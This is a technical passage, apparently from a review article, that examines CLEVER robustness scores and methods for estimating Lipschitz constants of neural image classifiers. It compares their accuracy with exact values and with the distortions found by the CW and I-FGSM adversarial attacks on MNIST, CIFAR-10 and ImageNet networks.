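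Weng and colleagues conclude from the averages that the two scores agree. The agreement is looser for individual images, where the larger score exceeded the other by 44% to 77% on average, depending on the target class and on which score was larger. If both constants were exact, both radii would be valid and one could use the larger for each image. With sampled constants, choosing the larger radius would also favour the score whose constant was more seriously underestimated.

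The method doesn't extend to ReLU networks. Their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so every sampled Hessian norm would be zero. The formula would then reduce to the margin divided by the slope at x0, which would not account for the corners, where a ReLU network's slope changes.

### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

Many users will encounter CLEVER through the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library of attacks, defences and robustness metrics that began at IBM. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes the same algorithm that Weng and colleagues published. It samples points uniformly from the ball, computes gradients of the difference between two logits, fits a reverse Weibull distribution and caps the score at R.

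According to the current documentation for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.metrics* module, its CLEVER function draws batches from a pool of random points instead of generating new points for each batch. By default, the pool is ten times the size of a batch. With Ns = 1,024, it holds 10,240 points, whereas the original algorithm would draw 512,000 for 500 batches. The pool would reduce the gradient computation by a factor of about 50 if the function computes each gradient once and reuses it.

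The documentation doesn't specify how the function forms batches from the pool. If it picks them at random, the batches overlap heavily. Each batch has about a 10% chance of including the steepest point in the pool, so that point would supply the maximum for about 50 of the 500 batches. In 99% of batches, the maximum would be one of the pool's 44 or so largest values. The maximum likelihood fit would treat the 500 maxima as independent even though many are repeats. Increasing the number of batches would add no new gradients, so a user would have to raise the pool factor or the batch size to examine more of the ball. The toolbox also starts the Weibull fit from a single shape value, 1 by default, while Weng and Zhang's script tries seven.

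It is less clear whether the toolbox computes the score from logits. Nicolae and colleagues write the algorithm in terms of logits, but the toolbox's general function for class gradients returns gradients of the softmax probabilities unless the caller asks for logits. The documented CLEVER functions have no setting for requesting logits. Weng and colleagues always use logits, which they say is why CLEVER isn't affected when a defence saturates the softmax by pushing the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that their gradients almost vanish.

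The choice between logits and probabilities can change the score drastically. Suppose there are two classes, the input has 784 dimensions, and the logit margin is 10 − 5t, where t is the distance moved in one particular direction. The boundary is at t = 2. The logit margin has a gradient norm of 5 everywhere, so the score from logits is 10/5 = 2, the true distance. The difference between the two probabilities is 0.9999 at the image, and its slope peaks at 2.5 on the boundary, so the exact Lipschitz constant would give a radius of 0.4, which is a valid but poor lower bound. But random points at a distance of 5 from the image are hardly any closer to the boundary than the image is. Even among 512,000 of them, the furthest in that direction would typically reach only about t = 0.85, where the slope is about 0.03. Dividing 0.9999 by that slope gives over 30, so the score would be capped at 5,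 two and a half times the true distance, unless the Weibull fit extrapolated to more than six times the steepest sampled slope.

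## How much do estimates of the same Lipschitz constant differ?

An error in the estimated Lipschitz constant directly causes an error in the CLEVER score. For most networks, nobody can check the estimate because the true constant is unknown. But there are several other ways to estimate or bound the constant, and one of them gives the exact value for very small networks. In the main comparison on such networks, the average estimates ranged from 42% below the exact value to eleven times that value.

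### What each method guarantees

| Method | Relation to the true constant | Region |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | Upper bound | Global |
| Fast-Lip, RecurJac | Upper bound | Local or global |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | Global |
| LipMIP | Exact | Local |
| Largest sampled gradient norm | Lower bound | Local or global |
| SeqLip | Upper bound if solved exactly, otherwise none | Global |
| CLEVER's fitted end | None | Local |
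| SLOPE | None | Local |

A certified radius requires the Lipschitz constant itself or an upper bound on it. A sampled gradient gives only a lower bound. If one point in the ball has a gradient norm of 7, the constant is at least 7, so no radius certified this way can exceed the margin divided by 7. CLEVER's fitted endpoint isn't guaranteed to be a bound in either direction, because the fit extrapolates beyond the largest sample and may overestimate or underestimate the constant.

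Gradient ascent also gives a lower bound, by starting at some point and moving towards larger gradient norms. Luo and colleagues used this kind of search to check their constants for activation functions, and they require the function to have first and second derivatives. Requiring a second derivative rules out ReLU networks, whose gradient is constant within each linear region, so small moves inside a region don't change the gradient norm. A search can instead move two points to maximise the ratio |h(x) − h(y)| / ‖x − y‖, which varies smoothly inside the regions.

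No fast method can be accurate on every network. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the global ℓ2 constant is NP-hard. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that even approximating the constant is hard when changes are measured in ℓ1 or ℓ∞. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d^(1−c) of the true constant for any c > 0, where d is the size of the network's description. This is a worst-case result, so a method may still do well on trained networks.

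### The product of layer norms

The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013. The product is an upper bound because each layer can stretch a change in its input by at most its own constant. In the ℓ2 norm, a linear layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, and a ReLU's constant is 1. Power iteration finds each spectral norm quickly, so the product is practical to compute for networks of almost any size.

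A network with two inputs, a and b, and two hidden units shows where the slack comes from. The hidden units are

h1 = max(0, 2a + b) and h2 = max(0, −2a + b)

Network A outputs h1 + h2 and network B outputs h1 − h2. In both networks, a step (a, b) changes the inputs to the hidden units by 2a + b and −2a + b, a change with squared length 8a² + 2b². The first layer stretches a step by at most a factor of √8, which it reaches when b = 0. The second layer's weights are (1, 1) in network A and (1, −1) in network B, and both have length √2. Multiplying the two layers' values gives √8 × √2 = 4 for either network.

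To find the true global constants, list the gradient for each combination of active units:

| Active units | Gradient of A | Norm | Gradient of B | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (0, 2) | 2 | (4, 0) | 4 |
| h1 only | (2, 1) | 2.24 | (2, 1) | 2.24 |
| h2 only | (−2, 1) | 2.24 | (2, −1) | 2.24 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

All four combinations occur somewhere, so the constant is √5 (about 2.24) for network A and 4 for network B. The product is exact for B and 79% too large for A. A step along a pushes the two hidden units in opposite directions. Network B subtracts one unit from the other, so the changes add up, while network A adds the units, so the changes cancel when both are active. The product is the same for both networks because it uses only the size of each weight matrix, which doesn't change when the sign of one weight is flipped.

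The product also doesn't depend on where the input is. Within a distance of 1 from the point a = 0, b = −3, neither unit is active, so the output doesn't change and the local constant is 0, but the product is still 4.

A deep network has a junction like this between each pair of adjacent layers, and the overestimates at these junctions multiply. If each junction added the same 79%, the product for a 34-layer network, which has 33 junctions, would be about 200 million times too large.

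### Tighter upper bounds

Fast-Lip, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced later in 2018, bounds the gradient over a ball around the input. As Luo and colleagues describe it, the method first computes a range for the input to each ReLU unit over the ball, then uses these ranges to sort the units into always active, never active, and could be either. For each coordinate of the gradient, it sums the contributions of the always-active units. It then adds every positive contribution from the units that could be either to get the largest possible value, or every negative one to get the smallest. Combining the largest absolute values of the coordinates gives a bound on the gradient norm.

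In a ball around a = 0, b = 0, each hidden unit of the example is active at some points and inactive at others. For network A, h1 can add 2 to the a-coordinate of the gradient and h2 can add −2, so the largest absolute value of that coordinate is 2. Each unit can add 1 to the b-coordinate, so its largest value is also 2. Fast-Lip bounds each coordinate separately and combines the two bounds into √(2² + 2²), or 2.83. No point reaches both maximums, because the a-coordinate has an absolute value of 2 only when exactly one unit is active, and the b-coordinate is 2 only when both are. In the ball of radius 1 around a = 0, b = 3, both units are always active, and Fast-Lip gives the exact local constants for the two networks, 2 and 4.

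RecurJac, from Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, also bounds each entry of the gradient. It works recursively through the layers and allows activation functions other than ReLU.

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, bounds the global ℓ2 constant without intervals. It relies on the fact that the slope of a ReLU between any two inputs is between 0 and 1. If a step changes a unit's input by Δu and its output by Δh, then

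Δh (Δu − Δh) ≥ 0

For a network with one hidden layer and a single output y, LipSDP gives the inequality for each unit i a weight λ_i ≥ 0. It then looks for the smallest t for which

(Δy)² + 2 Σ λ_i Δh_i (Δu_i − Δh_i) ≤ t ‖Δx‖²

holds for every Δx and every Δh, including combinations that no ReLU could produce. For real ReLU units the sum is never negative, so (Δy)² is at most t‖Δx‖², and √t is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Finding the best t and weights is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem for which standard solvers exist. For network A the best weight is 4/3 for each unit, which gives t = 16/3 and a bound of 2.31, only 3% above the true constant.

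### SeqLip

SeqLip, by Virmaux and Scaman, corrects the layer product for poor alignment between consecutive layers. Let u be the unit vector along which a layer's output changes when the layer stretches its input the most. Let v be the unit vector of changes to which the next layer responds most strongly. The ReLU units in between multiply each component by some slope t_i between 0 and 1. The largest overlap that can pass through is

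m = max over t of | Σ t_i v_i u_i |

Let r and r′ be the ratios of the second-largest to the largest singular value in the two layers. Luo and colleagues give the correction for this pair as a factor of

√( (1 − r − r′) m² + r + r′ + r r′ )

In network A, u is (1, −1)/√2 and v is (1, 1)/√2, so the best choice is to pass one component and block the other, which gives m = 1/2. With r = 1/2 and r′ = 0, the factor is 0.79, and the bound drops from 4 to 3.16. In network B, the two vectors match, so m = 1 and the bound stays at 4.

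| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 4 | 4 |
| SeqLip formula | 3.16 | 4 |
| Fast-Lip, ball around the origin | 2.83 | 4.12 |
| LipSDP | 2.31 | 4 |
| Exact | 2.24 | 4 |

Fast-Lip is better than the layer product on network A and slightly worse on network B, so neither is always the tighter bound.

Virmaux and Scaman also showed that if u and v are independent random directions, m approaches 1/π as the number of units grows. If the second singular values are also negligible, the bound for a network with L layers shrinks by a factor of π^(L−1). The layers of a trained network aren't independent, so this factor is only a rough guide to the size of the correction.

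Luo and colleagues present the SeqLip formula as an upper bound, while Jordan and Dimakis list SeqLip as a heuristic. Both are right, because they describe different versions. The formula gives an upper bound if the maximum over the ReLU slopes is exact. Jordan and Dimakis instead used a greedy search, which can miss the maximum and return a value that is not a proven bound.

### Exact constants

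Jordan and Dimakis's own method, LipMIP, computes the exact local Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network when input changes are measured in ℓ1 or ℓ∞. It finds the largest gradient norm by solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Continuous variables describe the input, and a 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU unit records whether the unit is active. Linear constraints link the 0-or-1 variables to the input and carry the gradient back through the layers.

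Jordan and Dimakis first had to deal with a flaw in backpropagation, which can compute the wrong slope at a ReLU's corner. For example, the function 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. PyTorch computes a slope of 2 at x = 0 because it sets the slope of a ReLU to 0 at its corner. A search over every point, including corners, could return such a false value. Jordan and Dimakis proved that this can't happen if the corners of different units are in general position, and that almost every ReLU network meets this condition.

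The running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound, but doesn't always save much time. On small random networks, computing the exact constant took 363 seconds on average. Stopping once the bound was guaranteed to be within 10% took 356 seconds. Stopping at 100% took 133 seconds and overestimated the constant by 92%. A much faster variant, LipLP, lets the switches take any value between 0 and 1, which also gives an upper bound.

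### The estimates against exact values

Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to measure the errors of the other methods. For the first test, they trained 20 networks with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST. They evaluated each network on 20 randomly placed ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1. For the second test, they trained 20 networks on artificial data with ten inputs and two classes, and evaluated them over the whole cube of inputs between 0 and 1. Both tests measured input changes in ℓ∞, so the constant is the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient. They ran CLEVER with its original settings of 500 batches of 1,024 points. The table gives each method's average time and its average error relative to the exact constant.

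| Method | MNIST error | MNIST time | Artificial data error | Artificial data time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 1,000 sampled gradients | −42% | 0.33 s | −33% | 0.30 s |
| CLEVER | −37% | 21 s | +28% | 1.8 s |
| LipMIP | 0 | 69 s | 0 | 39 s |
| LipLP | +39% | 0.23 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| Fast-Lip | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP | +114% | 21 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
| SeqLip, greedy | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% | 0.02 s |
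| Layer product | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% | under 0.001 s |

On the MNIST networks, CLEVER used 512 times as many gradients as the simple sampling method and added a Weibull fit, but this reduced the average error only from 42% to 37%. Dividing by an estimate 37% below the true constant gives a result 59% too high, so a CLEVER score based on that estimate could exceed the distance it is meant to bound from below.

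The shape of the ball helps explain why more samples made so little difference. If a hidden unit adds up 784 pixels with weights of 1 or −1, its input changes by 78.4 at the corner of the ball where every pixel moves by the full 0.1 in the worst direction. When each pixel moves at random within the same limits, the typical change is about 1.6. Random points therefore switch few units on or off, while the steepest gradient may need a combination of active units that occurs only near certain corners.

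On the artificial data, CLEVER's estimate was too high on average. No sampled gradient norm in the region can exceed the true constant, so the excess must come from the Weibull fit. This is direct evidence that the fitted endpoint need not equal the true constant for a ReLU network, whose gradients take only finitely many values. An overestimate of 28% lowers the quotient by 22%, so it doesn't make the network look more robust than it is. But we can't tell from the average how often the estimate was too low for an individual network.

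Fast-Lip gave a tighter upper bound than LipSDP on the MNIST networks but a much looser one on the artificial data. Fast-Lip's bound is tighter in a small ball because it can determine whether many of the units are active. In the full cube it probably can't do this for most units, and its ranges widen with every layer. LipSDP's bound is global, so it doesn't improve when the ball shrinks.

The comparison also puts LipSDP, SeqLip and the layer product at a disadvantage, because Jordan and Dimakis computed these three in ℓ2 and multiplied by √d, where d is the number of inputs, to convert them for ℓ∞. This factor, which is 28 for MNIST, is correct for the worst case, but the ℓ1 norm of a gradient is √d times its ℓ2 norm only when all its components have equal magnitude. Some of the error in those rows may therefore come from the conversion.

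### The same comparison in the ℓ1 norm

Jordan and Dimakis repeated the tests with input changes measured in ℓ1, for which the constant is the gradient's largest component. They also tested untrained random networks with 16 inputs. LipSDP's reported error on the MNIST networks rose to over 16,000%, but nearly all of that increase comes from again multiplying its ℓ2 bound by √d. A vector's largest component never exceeds its ℓ2 norm, so the ℓ2 bound is already valid here without the factor. The last row of the table gives their results with the factor removed.

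| Method | Random, whole cube | Artificial data, whole cube | MNIST, radius 0.1 | MNIST, radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 sampled gradients | −30% | −29% | −44% | −35% |
| CLEVER | −13% | +4% | −38% | −27% |
| Fast-Lip | +168% | +157% | +43% | +33% |
| LipSDP, as reported | +560% | +432% | +16,147% | +14,527% |
| LipSDP, without the factor | +65% | +68% | +480% | +422% |

(Jordan and Dimakis's results for the artificial data list CLEVER as exact and LipMIP as 4% off. The running times suggest that the two labels are swapped, and the table corrects this.)

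The SeqLip results also suggest a scaling problem. On the MNIST networks, the reported SeqLip value is about 16 times the layer product, even though SeqLip refines the layer product. Without the factor, LipSDP gives a tighter bound than Fast-Lip on the whole cube and a looser one on the small balls, as it did in ℓ∞.

CLEVER's estimate was again well below the exact constant on MNIST and much closer to it on the networks with 10 or 16 inputs. CLEVER's users care about image networks with at least 784 inputs, so the MNIST columns are more relevant. But those results come from networks with only 60 hidden units and from balls around random points instead of images of digits, so the size of the error could be quite different for a convolutional network at a real image.

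### How large a network can each method handle?

LipSDP's semidefinite program uses a matrix with one row for each input and each hidden unit, which comes to 844 rows for Jordan and Dimakis's MNIST networks. For an image classifier with 100,000 hidden units, the matrix would have over ten billion entries unless the method exploited some special structure. LipMIP may have to explore combinations of active units, and the number of combinations can double with each added unit. Jordan and Dimakis think LipMIP is unlikely to scale to very large image classifiers and offer it mainly as a standard for testing faster methods.

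A certified radius needs a constant for every rival class, so more classes require more computation. On small networks with 100 classes, Jordan and Dimakis replaced the separate constants with a single one that covers all the rivals. This was about 15 times faster on average, but they report that it made the robustness bound about 4.5 times looser.

The trade-off was much the same in 2026, when Luo and colleagues published their review. They describe CLEVER as scalable and often tight but without a certificate. LipSDP and LipMIP give much stronger guarantees but take considerably more computation, and they generally need additional information about the architecture to stay tractable. Neither method is therefore a practical way to check the constants for the ImageNet networks on which Weng and colleagues computed CLEVER scores.

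### SLOPE

Even two sampling methods can disagree widely. Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with Wood and Zhang's method, which they call SLOPE. It estimates the constant from slopes between pairs of random points instead of from gradient norms. Dividing the margin by this constant gives a score that can be compared with CLEVER's. The table shows average ℓ2 scores for randomly chosen target classes, before any cap at R = 5.

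| Network | MNIST: CLEVER | MNIST: SLOPE | CIFAR-10: CLEVER | CIFAR-10: SLOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 1.432 | 8.102 | 0.597 | 4.806 |
| Seven layers | 1.227 | 9.619 | 0.146 | 2.497 |
| Seven layers, distilled | 1.340 | 9.493 | 0.307 | 4.279 |
| Seven layers, bounded ReLU | 2.565 | 37.531 | 0.103 | 2.944 |

For the ordinary seven-layer MNIST network, the CW attack changed the prediction with an average distortion of 2.005. SLOPE's average score was 9.619, about 4.8 times as large, so SLOPE must have underestimated the constant by at least that factor for some images. Its average ℓ2 score exceeded the CW attack's average distortion for all eight networks and all three kinds of target class. Some of its average ℓ∞ scores were greater than 1, the largest possible change to a pixel.

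SLOPE fails here because the input has so many dimensions. For a linear margin, the slope between two points is the gradient's length times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line joining the points. In one dimension, the case Wood and Zhang studied, the gradient and the line are always parallel. In 784 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the slope is typically about 1/28 of the gradient's length. Even the largest of half a million such slopes would be only about a sixth of that length. CLEVER avoids this underestimate because it uses backpropagation to compute the gradient's full length at each point.

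If this explanation is right, the gap should be wider on CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, and it is. For the ordinary seven-layer network, SLOPE's score is 8 times CLEVER's on MNIST and 17 times CLEVER's on CIFAR-10. The ratio is also larger on CIFAR-10 for the other three networks.

### Values of 14 and a trillion

The widest reported gap comes from a deeper network. *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) estimates the global Lipschitz constant of ResNeXt-34, a 34-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The estimate, which is the largest gradient norm found on the test images, was usually close to 1 and never more than 14, while the products of layer norms were between 10^12 and 10^23.

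If both calculations are correct, the true constants lie between these figures. The upper figure is too large to be useful for certification. With a margin of 10, a constant of 10^12 gives a radius of 10^-11, far smaller than any change an 8-bit image can represent. The lower figure is a maximum over clean test images only, and a network could be much steeper elsewhere. Finlay and colleagues similarly note that the largest gradient norm over the training data "can be a gross underestimate", because the maximum should cover the whole domain.

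Later in the same paper, they call their estimate accurate and support this by comparing it with a Lipschitz constant for the dataset. That constant is 1 divided by the smallest ℓ2 distance between two training images of different classes, and it equals 0.364 for CIFAR-10 and 1.245 for CIFAR-100. But it is only another lower bound, because a network that labels every training image correctly with full confidence must be at least that steep somewhere and could be far steeper elsewhere. The match is also not very close. The undefended CIFAR-10 network had a largest gradient norm of 13.7, 38 times the dataset's constant.

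Much of the gap probably comes from the layer product, since poor alignment between layers could alone account for a large part of it. For a plain chain of 34 layers with independent random directions, Virmaux and Scaman's factor would be π^33, or about 10^16. ResNeXt-34 has connections that skip layers, so this figure only indicates the scale by which the product can overestimate the constant.

### Do the methods rank networks alike?

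An estimate that was always wrong by the same factor would still rank networks correctly. Jordan and Dimakis report each method's errors but not how well the methods' rankings agree, and the errors vary too much to assume agreement. If one of their MNIST networks and one of their networks trained on artificial data had the same ℓ∞ constant, and each method made its average error for that kind of network, Fast-Lip would make the network trained on artificial data look three times as steep as the MNIST network. LipSDP would make it look about a third less steep.

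The errors also change with training and architecture. As Jordan and Dimakis trained a network on artificial data with two inputs, the gap between the other methods' values and the exact constant grew. When they trained networks of different widths on one dataset, the exact constant rose only slightly with width, while the errors of the fast methods kept increasing. Someone who relied on those methods could conclude that widening a network makes it much steeper, when most of the increase is error. The exact constant rose roughly exponentially with depth, so a comparison between a shallow and a deep network is more likely to hold despite the errors.

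Weng and colleagues' averages allow a direct comparison of CLEVER and SLOPE, because both scores use the same margins and differ only in the constant. On CIFAR-10, both methods rank the network with one hidden layer first and the distilled network second, but they rank the other two in opposite orders. On MNIST, both rank the network with bounded ReLU first, but SLOPE's order for the other three is the reverse of CLEVER's. CLEVER's scores for those three differ by only 17%, so its order there may be fragile, but someone comparing a defended network with an undefended one would want to measure differences of this kind.

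## How closely did CLEVER match attacks and exact answers in its authors' experiments?

A score built on a poor estimate of the Lipschitz constant may still be useful if the distance it gives is about right. In the paper that introduced CLEVER, Weng and colleagues tested its distances against the distortions that two attacks found on the same images. Several of these researchers then wrote two more papers in 2018, on certified radii, which also report CLEVER scores next to attack distortions and, for a few very small networks, the exact minimum adversarial perturbation.

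### Eleven networks and two attacks

Weng and colleagues trained four networks each on MNIST and CIFAR-10. One had a single hidden layer of softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU, and another was a seven-layer convolutional network. The other two were versions of the seven-layer network, one defended with defensive distillation and one with bounded ReLU. For ImageNet they used three public networks, ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and MobileNet.

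They attacked every network with CW and I-FGSM. CW ran for 1,000 iterations on each image, or 2,000 on MNIST, and I-FGSM ran for 50. Fifty iterations weren't enough to defeat the distilled networks, so they raised the number to 250 on CIFAR-10 and 500 on MNIST. Both attacks then succeeded on every image.

The targeted tests used 500 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet. Each image had three target classes: the second most probable class, a random class and the least likely class. The untargeted tests used 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the untargeted averages. Its ℓ∞ attack results are for I-FGSM, which found smaller average distortions than CW on all eight networks.

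| Network | CW, ℓ2 | CLEVER, ℓ2 | Ratio | I-FGSM, ℓ∞ | CLEVER, ℓ∞ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.113 | 0.819 | 0.74 | 0.178 | 0.041 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, seven layers | 1.500 | 0.721 | 0.48 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.20 |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.548 | 0.865 | 0.56 | 0.283 | 0.063 | 0.22 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 | 0.62 | 0.285 | 0.065 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.253 | 0.219 | 0.87 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.31 |
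| CIFAR-10, seven layers | 0.195 | 0.072 | 0.37 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.285 | 0.130 | 0.46 | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.159 | 0.045 | 0.28 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.08 |

CLEVER scores can agree with an attack's distortions in three ways. They can be similar in size, rank networks in the same order, or stay below the attack's distortion on every image, as a lower bound must. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

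### Size

In the ℓ2 norm, the average CLEVER score was between 28% and 87% of the CW attack's average distortion. This ratio varied by a factor of three even among networks trained on the same dataset, so a user can't recover the attack's result by multiplying all scores by a constant.

I-FGSM's distortions were about 3 to 13 times as large as the ℓ∞ scores. The upper end of that range is unreliable, partly because of rounding. The score for the CIFAR-10 network with bounded ReLU was printed as 0.001, which could mean 0.0005 to 0.0015, so its ratio could be from about 8 to 27.

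The smallest ε that Weng and colleagues gave I-FGSM was 0.01, so the attack could seldom produce a distortion much below that. For runner-up targets on ImageNet, its average was 0.010 or 0.011 on all three networks, which suggests that the smallest setting was enough for the attack to succeed on nearly every image. CW achieved a lower average of 0.006 on MobileNet. I-FGSM's CIFAR-10 averages are also close to 0.01, so some of the ℓ∞ gap on that dataset probably comes from I-FGSM's settings.

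Weng and colleagues suggest using the gap between score and attack as a "security checkpoint", because a large gap may mean that a stronger attack exists. They also take the small ℓ2 gaps on most ImageNet images as a sign that CW is close to the best possible attack. But a gap has three possible causes. The attack may have missed a smaller change, the Lipschitz radius may be far below the true distance even with the right constant, or the estimate of the constant may be wrong. The score and the attack result alone aren't enough to tell which cause is responsible. A small gap is also weak evidence that the attack is near the best possible, because a score that is too high would also make the gap small.

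CW did not always find the smallest ℓ2 distortion. On the distilled CIFAR-10 network with the least likely class as the target, its distortion averaged 2.065. I-FGSM, which isn't designed to keep the ℓ2 norm small, averaged 1.540 on the same images.

### Rank

Someone choosing between networks may care only about their order. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. If d is the difference between a network's two ranks, and there are n networks without ties, the correlation is

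1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

On MNIST, CW's untargeted ℓ2 distortions rank the distilled network first, followed by the seven-layer, bounded-ReLU and single-hidden-layer networks. CLEVER also ranks the distilled network first, but it puts the seven-layer network last instead of second, which moves the other two up one place each. The squared rank differences add up to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. On CIFAR-10, the two methods differ only in the order of the top two networks, and the correlation is 0.8.

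Pooling all eight networks raises the correlation to about 0.9, but most of that comes from the difference between the datasets, which can be found without a robustness score. Every MNIST network has a larger distortion and a larger CLEVER score than every CIFAR-10 network. With that separation, the correlation would average 0.76 if CLEVER ordered the networks within each dataset at random, and would be 0.52 if it reversed both orders.

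The targeted averages allow the same calculation for each kind of target:

| ℓ2 comparison with CW | MNIST, four networks | CIFAR-10, four networks | ImageNet, three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.4 | 0.8 | not tested |
| Runner-up target | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Random target | −0.6 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Least likely target | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

CLEVER does well on CIFAR-10 and badly on MNIST, where all three targeted correlations are negative. For random targets on ImageNet, it ranks the three networks in the opposite order to the CW attack. CW's distortions were 0.647 for ResNet-50, 0.603 for MobileNet and 0.595 for Inception-v3, while the CLEVER scores were 0.299, 0.439 and 0.466 respectively. The distortions differ by less than 10%, so CW's order may not be reliable. But CLEVER makes ResNet-50 look much less robust than the other two, which CW's results don't support.

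Four networks provide very little evidence in either direction. There are only 24 ways to order them, so a random order has a 4 in 24 chance of a correlation of at least 0.8 and a 9 in 24 chance of at least 0.4. The rows of the table aren't independent tests either, since they come from the same networks. Different attacks also sometimes rank the networks differently. In ℓ∞, the CIFAR-10 network with a single hidden layer is slightly less robust than the one with bounded ReLU under CW, but more robust under I-FGSM.

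### Validity as a lower bound

If every score is a valid lower bound, no score can exceed the attack's distortion for the same image, so the average score can't exceed the average distortion. Suppose an attack changes one image by 1 and another by 3, for an average distortion of 2. Valid scores for these images are at most 1 and 3, so they average at most 2. If the scores average 2.5, at least one is too high.

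This happened in five of the 33 combinations of network and target class for which Weng and colleagues report targeted ℓ2 averages:

| Network | Target class | CLEVER | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Least likely | 3.312 | 2.349 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Random | 2.565 | 1.923 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Runner-up | 1.583 | 1.404 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 1.383 | 1.128 |
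| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 0.599 | 0.262 |

In the first row, the scores exceeded the distortions by 0.963 on average. If Weng and colleagues capped each score at R = 5, as their algorithm requires, no score could exceed its distortion by more than 5, so at least 19% of the scores were too high.

For the two networks with one hidden layer, the CLEVER scores hardly changed with the target class, although CW's distortion changed a lot. On CIFAR-10, CW needed an average distortion of 0.262 to reach the runner-up class and 1.123 to reach the least likely class, while the CLEVER scores for those targets were 0.599 and 0.620. On MNIST, CW's distortion more than doubled and the scores again hardly changed. Neither network would be in the table if its runner-up score had fallen in proportion to CW's distortion.

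An average below the attack's average proves nothing about individual images, because low scores can hide high ones. For ImageNet, Weng and colleagues also counted the images for which the ℓ2 score exceeded CW's distortion:

| Network | Least likely target | Random target | Runner-up target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Inception-v3 | 25% | 23% | 15% |

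For Inception-v3 with random targets, the average score was 0.466 and the attack's average distortion was 0.595, but nearly a quarter of the individual scores were invalid because they exceeded the attack's distortion. Weng and colleagues say that they exceeded it only slightly. The small gap makes the errors less serious if the score is used as a rough distance, but not if it is used as a bound.

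These percentages are minimum error rates, since a score can exceed the true distance without exceeding the distortion the attack found. The further that distortion is above the true distance, the more errors the test can miss. In ℓ∞ the error rate was 0% for all three networks and both attacks, but the average distortions were at least three times the average scores and usually much more, so a score could have been twice the true distance and still passed. Among the CIFAR-10 and MNIST averages, only one ℓ∞ score exceeded the better attack's distortion, at 0.014 against 0.013 for I-FGSM. This was again for the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer and runner-up targets.

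No average untargeted CLEVER score exceeded the attack's average distortion. This may be partly because an untargeted score is the smallest of nine targeted scores, and the smallest of nine noisy estimates tends to be too low. CW's average distortion changed by no more than 5% between runner-up and untargeted attacks on any of the eight networks, while CLEVER's average was between 13% and 63% lower in the untargeted tests than in the runner-up tests. The two tests used different numbers of images, but that hardly affected the attack's averages. The drop in CLEVER's averages also counts against using the runner-up score as a substitute that takes less computation than the untargeted score, at least on these two datasets.

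### Did the defended networks become more robust?

Weng and colleagues emphasize that CLEVER scores rose for every defended network except the one with bounded ReLU on CIFAR-10, and take this as a sign that the defences made the networks more resilient. The next table compares the change in the average ℓ2 score with the change in CW's average distortion, both relative to the undefended seven-layer network.

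| Defence and target | MNIST: CW | MNIST: CLEVER | CIFAR-10: CW | CIFAR-10: CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, untargeted | +3% | +20% | +46% | +81% |
| Distillation, runner-up | +3% | +35% | +57% | +79% |
| Distillation, random | +12% | +9% | +68% | +110% |
| Distillation, least likely | +11% | +22% | +147% | +122% |
| Bounded ReLU, untargeted | −11% | +16% | −18% | −38% |
| Bounded ReLU, runner-up | −7% | +60% | −19% | −58% |
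| Bounded ReLU, random | −4% | +109% | −19% | −29% |
| Bounded ReLU, least likely | −1% | +163% | −51% | −10% |

For defensive distillation, the attack and the score always move in the same direction. The attacks that Carlini and Wagner broke the defence with had shown that it doesn't prevent adversarial examples, and CLEVER doesn't suggest that it does. It credits distillation with a modest gain on MNIST and about a doubling on CIFAR-10. (The 147% is too high, because I-FGSM found smaller ℓ2 changes than CW did on that network. Using I-FGSM's average for the distilled network reduces it to 84%.)

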